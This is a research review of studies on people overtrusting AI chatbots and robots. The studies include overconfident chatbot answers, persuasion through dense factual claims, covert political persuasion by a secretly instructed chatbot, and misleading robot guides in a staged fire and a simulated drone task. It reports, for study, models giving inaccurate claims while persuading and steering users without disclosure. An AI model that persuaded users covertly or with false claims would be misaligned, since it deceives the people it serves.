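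A second set of experiments varied the length of the chatbot's explanation and how certain it said it was. Depending on the question, participants read only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a short explanation, or a long one, typically 64 to 115 words. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. "I am sure" also raised people's confidence, and "I am not sure" lowered it. Length gave no indication of which answers to believe, but stated certainty could be a useful signal if it matched the model's real chance of being right.

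Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models may sound surer than they should. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A model may also generate text that supports an answer it has already given. Newer models may also decline to answer less often. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all* describes research in which more advanced models got more questions right, but were also more likely to give a wrong answer when they could have said "I don't know". The models Steyvers and colleagues tested are old, so the gaps they measured may be a different size in current models.

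A machine's confidence can also affect how people judge themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants became more confident in their own judgements when an AI expressed more confidence, and remained so after the AI was removed. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people who used AI for logical reasoning overestimated how well they had done. Technical knowledge may not prevent this. WBUR (2026) reports a study in which people with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. In the flood experiment, people who were more familiar with AI terms also sided with the assistant more often.

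### Whether people can detect a wrong answer

The six questions were chosen because a chatbot fails on them, so they can't show how often chatbots harm people in ordinary use. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to three newer models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied either model's answers would have earned 40 cents under the payment rule, whereas copying was costly in the experiments.

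All three models answered the question about Monica's vehicle wrongly. GPT-5.5 said it was a scooter, Gemini said she had no car of her own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was a Toyota Auris and cited an online database of cars in films. Better models make such errors less often, but users still have to notice the errors that remain.

Participants could reasonably expect a chatbot to know about films, and they had little chance of noticing its errors. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice couldn't have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Telling whether people detect failure or simply accept whatever a chatbot offers requires comparing their responses to right and wrong advice, and the film experiments had no condition with reliable advice.

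Shaw and Nave made this comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. It had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

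People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they detected some errors, but far too few. People without the chatbot got only 46% of the puzzles right, so some of those who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake anyway. But accuracy was only 32% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, which is a clearer sign of harm. Where it was right, accuracy was 71%.

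The chatbot helped slightly more than it harmed. Averaged across the two kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, 5 points more than those without it, but their confidence was 12 points higher. Confidence was not detectably lower among people who happened to see more wrong answers from the chatbot. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

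Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of a machine's answer "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes their theory as a claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. That claim is much broader than puzzles with planted errors can support. In a later experiment, small payments and feedback after each puzzle reduced cognitive surrender but did not eliminate it.

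*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to recognise a bad chatbot over several conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for one of the options. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

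When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and assistants with a bad record 21%. For participants without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two records as equally persuasive in that case, so the higher figure for bad records doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot that is always wrong. These participants learned very little about the assistant's accuracy from four conversations full of bad arguments.

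Students in a pilot study got only 47% of the questions right, so most participants had little knowledge to check the arguments against. Even so, the conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the assistant's answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which hints that warmth can add to the influence of a fluent argument, but the researchers did not assign assistants to flatter or not.

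People relied heavily on the assistants from their first conversations, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that an assistant had been wrong.

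## Political chatbots that persuade with many factual claims

Chatbots change political opinions more by supplying facts than by telling stories or drawing out the other person's views. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The models argued for 707 positions on subjects such as health care, immigration and tax.

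Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final agreement with that of a group that had no such discussion. The difference averaged 9.4 points. Political questions rarely have a correct answer, so a change of opinion isn't overreliance. But the models backed their positions with factual claims, which can be wrong, and the researchers checked 466,769 of them.

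The researchers compared how much model size, post-training (later training that shapes how a model behaves) and personalisation affected a model's persuasiveness. One kind of post-training produced a "reward model" that predicted how far each possible reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then sent whichever of at least 12 candidate replies had the largest predicted shift.

| Change | Persuasion before (points) | Gain (points) |
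|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness came from their developer's post-training, and it was larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasion. Personalisation had little effect, even when a model knew the participant's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion.

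The instruction to use facts was one of eight that the researchers assigned at random. The plainest told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for stories, for appeals to the user's moral values, or for "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first listens at length to the other person's views. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Deep canvassing is probably the warmest of the eight approaches, so its weaker result counts against the idea that chatbots persuade by being friendly. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare how warm the approaches seemed, and they point out that listening may work badly only when a machine does it.

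### Why many claims look like competence

The persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of these claims in a conversation its "information density". When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was strong but imprecisely estimated (0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99). Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

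Suppose a voter asks two chatbots whether a city should cap rents. One answers that caps tend to discourage building. The other names three cities, the year each passed its law and the percentage by which building permits then fell. The second chatbot seems better informed, even if the voter checks none of this. It is reasonable to judge people by such details, because learning them takes time and someone who invents them may get caught. But a language model can produce a precise figure as easily as a vague remark, so such details are weaker evidence that it is well informed.

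This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly, because participants did not rate how competent the models seemed. They did report how much they had learned, and persuasion also rose with reported learning.

Chatbots may be making more factual claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a newer model the same persuasion instructions. The model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the *Science* experiments, though the comparison between models wasn't controlled.

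### The loss of accuracy

In the *Science* experiments, 81% of claims were accurate by a lenient standard, which required only a score above 50 out of 100 from a language model with web search. The model's scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive models were less accurate when instructed to use more facts. Accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

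Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective methods. Such a chatbot would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. The approximate number of inaccurate claims that a person reads is therefore

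$$22.5 \times 0.30 \approx 6.8 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 5.6 \times 0.16 \approx 0.9$$

or about seven in place of one.

Persuasion doesn't always reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained open models to imitate earlier successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion stayed about the same. Using a reward model made the same open models more persuasive and only 2.2 percentage points less accurate. The large drops in accuracy occurred with particular commercial models and instructions, so other models may not show them.

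### Debate champions and professional canvassers

If persuasion depends on producing many claims quickly, a machine should beat even skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 argued for the same positions.

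| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who first opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so a belief that machines are objective is unlikely to explain the AI's lead, although some participants may have guessed.

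The researchers next let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed them which of their own conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, and their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. A small gain was to be expected, since at 0.3 points per claim, 1.6 extra claims should add only about half a point.

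Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

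Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower on 100-point scales. They rated how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation between 6 and 7 points lower, but said it seemed more human. The drop in persuasion therefore coincided mainly with a drop in apparent knowledge, though people also felt less understood. This is some of the better evidence that competence matters more than warmth in political persuasion, but it is indirect because slowing the AI changed several things at once. For example, people who wait a minute and a half for a short reply also have more time to think of objections.

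The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. The researchers report that the coached debaters made about five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. When the analysis included the slowed AI and adjusted for the number of claims, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI (p = .07). The debaters may have chosen better claims or been easier to relate to.

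A final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity, and others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

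The donations don't show that the AI beat the canvassers on facts alone. Participants rated its arguments as stronger, but they also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. As with the invented wildlife charity, they gave these ratings after donating, which may have raised the ratings. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also easier than promising a monthly payment.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

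### Good evidence or the appearance of it

People should change their minds when they learn relevant facts, and a chatbot that persuades with good evidence may leave them better informed. But a chatbot can also persuade by seeming well informed, which can convince people of false claims as well as true ones. These effects are hard to separate, because a true and relevant statistic also makes a chatbot look knowledgeable.

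One approach is to see whether false claims persuade as well as true ones. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted an equation of this form across their experimental conditions:

$$\text{persuasion} = a + b \times \text{all claims} + c \times \text{inaccurate claims}$$

Here an accurate claim adds *b* and an inaccurate one adds *b* + *c*. False claims work as well as true ones if *c* is zero, and have no effect if *c* equals −*b*. The researchers found no significant positive value of *c*, so they had no evidence that false claims worked better than true ones, but this doesn't show whether they worked equally well or less well.

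The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance, and the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Because accuracy changed so little, the experiment is weak evidence about how accuracy affects persuasion.

The debater experiments provide stronger evidence of a problem. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If people believed these false claims, they overtrusted their source, even if they ended up with a reasonable opinion.

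However, believing a false statistic is different from being impressed by the number of statistics. Someone who reads that rent caps halved building in a certain city, and then opposes rent caps, may be reasoning well from a false premise. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or people may treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Only the last would be persuasion by appearance, with quantity acting as the kind of cue Chaiken described. The three reasons can't be distinguished using their data, but an experiment could separate them by keeping the number of claims the same and varying how relevant they are.

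Research on conspiracy theories suggests that the content of a chatbot's argument matters. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had 2,193 adults in the United States describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the first of two experiments, a chatbot that argued against the theory with evidence lowered their confidence by 10.9 points. A chatbot instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by 3.8 points, although it told more stories and appealed more to empathy.

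Another version used half as many words and a third fewer claims, and lowered confidence by 13.8 points. If the effect came from sheer quantity, this version should have lowered confidence less. The experiment could have missed a reduction in the effect of less than about six points, so quantity may still have mattered somewhat. The chatbot was slightly more persuasive to people who trusted AI more, but it also worked on people who trusted AI less than average, which suggests that they weren't simply deferring to a machine.

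The chatbot in those conversations had an advantage because the theories it argued against are often false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. An argument full of apparent facts can therefore lead people towards the truth or away from it, and they may need another source to tell which.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers asked people to discuss a particular subject. The same is true of the survey experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, in which Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that language models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. In ordinary use, people seldom raise politics with a chatbot.

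Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could influence people during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. They secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

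The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour. Eight weeks of covert argument moved this hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

Covert argument failed partly because it was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. On the full opinion scale, covert argument had an estimated effect of 0.034 standard deviations across the whole group, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Rarity explains only part of this gap, because the estimate was still only 0.068 among people who received covert argument because of the hidden instruction. The covert remarks were also short, with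 a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade when they supply a lot of information, although the experiment did not vary the length of the remarks separately.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas some had heard the covert arguments weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues planned a later survey but did not run it, so they don't know how much of the 21 points lasted. The debater experiments suggest most of it would have faded within months.

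A company that wanted to influence its users could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully than this one did, but users might notice. Users found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were slightly less willing to keep using it. The open conversation seemed far more biased than a neutral chat, and far more like an attempt to persuade, yet it changed many more opinions. A chatbot can evidently persuade people who don't think it is impartial.

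## Robots that misled people in a staged fire and a simulated strike

Trusting a robot guide in a fire is riskier than believing a chatbot's false statistic about rent caps, because a person led the wrong way could die and has only moments to decide. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire to see whether people would trust a robot guide that had just made mistakes. According to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

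### The smoke and the marked exit

The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know there would be an emergency. They followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and a hidden researcher controlled it. Slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, titled *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, show that the robot led 13 of the 26 people efficiently. It led the other 13 by a roundabout route, entering the wrong room and circling twice before it found the conference room.

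While the participants read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Anyone who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the door where participants had entered the building, but nobody used it.

Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people began the test, but two never left the conference room and the researchers removed two others from the study. The figure "all 26" leaves out these four people. Of the 28 who remained in the study, 26 followed the robot, which is still remarkable.

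Since everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment couldn't measure how much the bad navigation had reduced trust. The 13 people who saw it may have trusted the robot less, but still enough to follow it. With a group that small, the true share of people who would follow such a robot could be as low as about 75%.

Following the robot was not clearly a mistake, either. It pointed to a real exit, and the hallway people had come through was full of smoke. Gizmodo Australia similarly notes that participants might have assumed someone had programmed the robot to choose the best exit. But the robot had been unable to find a conference room, which should have worried them.

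### Sixteen more people

The researchers then ran three small tests with 16 more volunteers to find out what would make people stop following the robot. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and a researcher said it had broken down. All five people who saw this still followed it in the staged fire, according to Computerworld. Another test, which Wagner's slides call "immobilized robot", also had five participants.

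In the last test, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking part of the doorway. Two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that, overall, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. The figures for the immobilised robot in the table below are these totals minus those for the other groups.

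| What the robot had done | People | Followed it | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led them efficiently to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Led them by a roundabout route | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped, and a researcher called it broken | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Immobilised | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, obstructed room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The dark room is the clearest case of overreliance because it had no visible way out, but it is also where people resisted the robot most. Four of the six failed to take the safe exit, but only two did what the robot told them. Six people are too few to give a useful percentage. Press accounts often blurred these differences. Computerworld wrote that all 26 had seen the robot enter the wrong room, and Robinette's own remark that "all of the volunteers followed" does not fit the count of 42.

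### Simulations in which mistakes did matter

Robinette had expected people to abandon a robot that performed badly because they had done so on a computer. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two online experiments that the researchers had submitted for publication before the staged fire. Participants had to find their way out of a virtual building twice, and each time they could choose a robot as a guide. In the first round, the robot went directly to the exit for some participants. For others, it wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit, or went to the wrong corner and stopped. The results cover the people who chose the robot in the first round, 90 in each experiment.

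In one experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds. After the robot failed, 42 of 60 participants chose it again, compared with 25 of 30 after it succeeded. Nearly half of those 42 did not say they trusted it. Several chose it out of curiosity, and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none. These people relied on the robot while having little trust in it. The researchers concluded that small sums of money may be a bad way to study trust in dangerous situations.

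In the other experiment, people were told to act as if they were in a real emergency and given 60 seconds to "survive". Failure mattered much more here, as only 31 of the 60 people who had seen the robot fail chose it again, compared with 29 of the 30 who had seen it succeed. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped in the wrong place made no detectable difference.

About half of the people in a simulated emergency gave up on a robot that had failed them, while none of the 13 people in the smoke did. The physical fire was not the only difference between the two experiments. The simulated robot had failed at the same task it was about to attempt again, and people had "died" as a result, whereas the real robot had only been slow to find a meeting room. People at their computers also had to decide in advance whether they wanted a guide, after reading that about half of people survived without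 one. In the real hallway, the robot was already there and pointing.

That last difference may be important. Wagner's slides describe further simulations in which a robot apologised for a mistake or promised to do better. This restored people's trust if the robot did it during the emergency, while they were choosing an exit, but not straight after the mistake. A robot's behaviour while people are deciding may influence them more than its record does.

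### Why people followed

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" for people under time pressure. Participants' explanations partly support this. In *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots*, Larson reports that they said they had trusted the robot because of its "emergency guide" sign. If the sign was responsible, fewer people should follow the same robot without it, which Robinette hoped to test. The expert label that Krop and colleagues gave their digital mentor worked similarly, by attributing to it an ability that nobody had checked.

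If time pressure were the cause instead, people would notice the other exit if they had longer to look. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in emergencies tend to be tense and confused, and react to a robot without considering how well it performs. But a deadline alone can't explain the result, because half of the people in the simulated emergency rejected the bad robot despite a countdown in the middle of the screen. Perhaps smoke and a loud alarm create a different kind of pressure from a countdown.

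People may also have followed the robot because they saw no better guide. Wagner notes in his slides that participants concentrated on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. Still, they knew of another way out, the door they had just entered by. People usually prefer to leave a building that way, but the participants followed the robot instead.

If a lack of other guidance explains the result, people should follow a robot less when they can see an alternative. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner tested this in a simulation with 480 people. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or in a figure of eight around an office, and then an emergency began. In some versions, a crowd ran the opposite way. The table shows the results for a robot that accompanied people towards the exit.

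| | Followed a robot that had made no mistake | Followed a robot that had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

Far fewer people followed the robot when there was a crowd to follow instead, as this explanation predicts. In the staged fire, each person faced the robot alone. The robot's mistake also seems to have reduced following more when there was a crowd (by 33 points) than when there wasn't (by 15), although this difference could be due to chance. However, the crowd was no better informed than the robot, so people who followed it instead may still have been following an unreliable guide.

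In a pilot study for the same simulation, only 64% of people rated the figure of eight as bad guidance. Some of the 13 people the real robot led to the wrong room may also not have seen that as bad guidance.

People may instead have trusted the experimenters, which would weaken the experiment's findings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations from the researchers' paper: participants may have felt they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study. Their low ratings of the emergency's realism fit this account. If it is correct, people who don't know they are in an experiment should be much harder to lead.

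Wagner's slides describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students who didn't know they were in an experiment to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Fifteen students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Evidently people will do risky things for a robot even when they have no experimenter to please. But these students were in no hurry and faced no fire, so the study doesn't show why people followed the robot through the smoke.

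*The Development of Overtrust* proposes that people in danger shift responsibility to the robot. If so, they should rely on it more as the danger grows. But in the online experiments, 85% of people initially chose the robot when money was at stake, and only 70% did when their simulated survival was. Many of those who declined said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The two experiments used different robots and instructions, so the comparison is only rough evidence against the idea.

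The staged fire did not vary the robot's sign, the time available, the visibility of the exit or the presence of experimenters, so its results can't show which of these explanations is right. A claimed role and the lack of a visible alternative seem the most likely, since some other evidence supports each. Friendliness is an unlikely cause because the robot, a wheeled machine with a sign and pointing arms, had done little that would make people like it.

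### Few attempts to repeat the fire

Nobody appears to have repeated the staged fire directly. Such experiments are expensive, and they require researchers to deceive people and frighten them safely. In 2021, Wagner knew of only one test by another group in which a physical robot guided people in a mock evacuation. That robot persuaded about 12% of people to follow it, compared with 26 out of 26 in the staged fire, although the task was different.

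*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the original work left many factors unexplored and proposes virtual reality as a substitute. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) ran a physical evacuation with 14 people, but used it to predict how evacuees move. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019), from the original team, write in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that their experiments partly support and partly conflict with their theory of trust.

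### A robot that disagreed at random

Wagner later worked with researchers at the University of California, Merced, on a task in which following the machine was more clearly a mistake. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine directing drone strikes. Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation a strike can cause. The researchers also told them that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so they could not simply refuse to fire.

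In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and the robot commented on that answer. The participant then fired a missile or withdrew.

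The robot had said when it introduced itself that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact it couldn't see the images, and it contradicted each participant in half of the rounds regardless of who was right. Participants never learned which answers were correct.

| | Experiment 1 (135 students) | Experiment 2 (423 adults online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
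| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A robot that contradicts people at random will mostly contradict them when they are right, because they are right more often than not. In the first experiment, someone who ignored the robot would have kept an accuracy of about 72%. After the robot disagreed, participants did little better than chance in that experiment and worse than chance in the second. The losses of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to the rounds with disagreement, and were about half as large over all 12 rounds.

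People did show some judgement. They were more likely to stand by an answer if it was right. They also changed their answers less often when they had first identified civilians than when they had identified enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. They suggest that people might therefore resist a bad recommendation to harm someone more than a bad recommendation to hold back.

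One might expect people to stop listening to a partner who disagrees with them half the time. But that depends on how good they think they are themselves. If a participant is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated, then

$$\text{share of rounds with disagreement} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

With *p* at 0.72, a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with the participant in about a third of the rounds, and a robot that guessed would disagree in half. But if the participant is guessing, so that *p* is 0.5, they would disagree in half the rounds however good the robot is. People could therefore infer from frequent disagreement that somebody was guessing, but not whether it was them or the robot.

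Most participants seem to have concluded that they were the ones who were mistaken. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Deferring to the robot was reasonable given those beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong, because participants had some ability at the task and the robot had none.

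Those who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with (49 out of 100 in the first experiment, compared with 66 for those who held firm), and they stayed about as unsure afterwards, so they deferred to the robot without being convinced. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was random and therefore no evidence that they were right. A count of reversed decisions doesn't include this unwarranted rise in confidence, which in a real operation might lead a commander to stop looking for further evidence.

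### A human body and a reputation for intelligence

The first experiment found no difference in how often people followed a life-sized humanoid robot in the room and the same robot projected on a screen. The second compared three machines on screen. When a machine disagreed with them, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications if it was a humanoid that spoke and gestured, 68.9% if it was a plain device that spoke the same words, and 65.1% if it was the plain device giving its verdicts in a text box.

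Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike interaction modestly increases trust, but even this may overstate the effect. With about 140 people per machine, gaps of three or four points could easily be chance. Their significant result comes from comparing each machine's effect when it disagreed with its effect when it agreed. People who gave in to the text box also became slightly more confident, by 6.8 points compared with 2.6 for the humanoid, so a humanlike body evidently wasn't needed to mislead people.

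Participants rated the three machines as similarly likeable, so the study did not test warmth. It still adds to the evidence that liking a machine is different from following it.

Perceived intelligence better predicted what people did. In both experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent more often reversed their answers and changed their decisions about firing when it disagreed. Ratings of its ability at this task showed the same pattern. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar link with ChatGPT and general knowledge, so it is not limited to robots or frightening tasks.

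Neither study varied how intelligent the machine seemed, and participants in this one all gave their ratings after the last round, when deferring to the robot may already have raised those ratings. People who thought the robot was intelligent also tended to like it more, so it is hard to attribute the effect to competence alone.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military targeting, and their participants were students and online workers. They still worry about real strikes because armed forces are bringing AI into targeting decisions. They cite US Army work on algorithms that identify targets for a drone to destroy if a human operator concurs. An operator who deferred as readily as these participants did would be a weak safeguard. The researchers also cite reports that the Israeli military was using AI to automate the targeting of suspected enemy operatives.

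### Cadets who doubted a robot's morals

Military cadets are somewhat closer to the people who would use such systems. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 cadets work for three months in command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped them validate targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

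At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill six million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill four million. The cadets chose, received written advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The assistant then advised them to minimise civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

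In their written explanations, cadets advised by a robot often questioned its right to advise them. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," wrote one. Another found the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. One cadet with a human adviser called him an idiot, but nobody in that group doubted that the adviser could reason morally.

After the first advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. There is no sign that the doubts about machines made the robot less influential overall, but the groups are too small to rule out a difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. The cadets who changed their answers may not be the ones who wrote about their distrust, so this doesn't show that individuals said one thing and did another.

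The changes also shouldn't be called obedience. The advice drew attention to the total number of deaths, which might have moved some people whoever raised it. Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without advice. Few cadets said they were just following the assistant, though people may not know why they changed their minds. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, a change can't count as overreliance.

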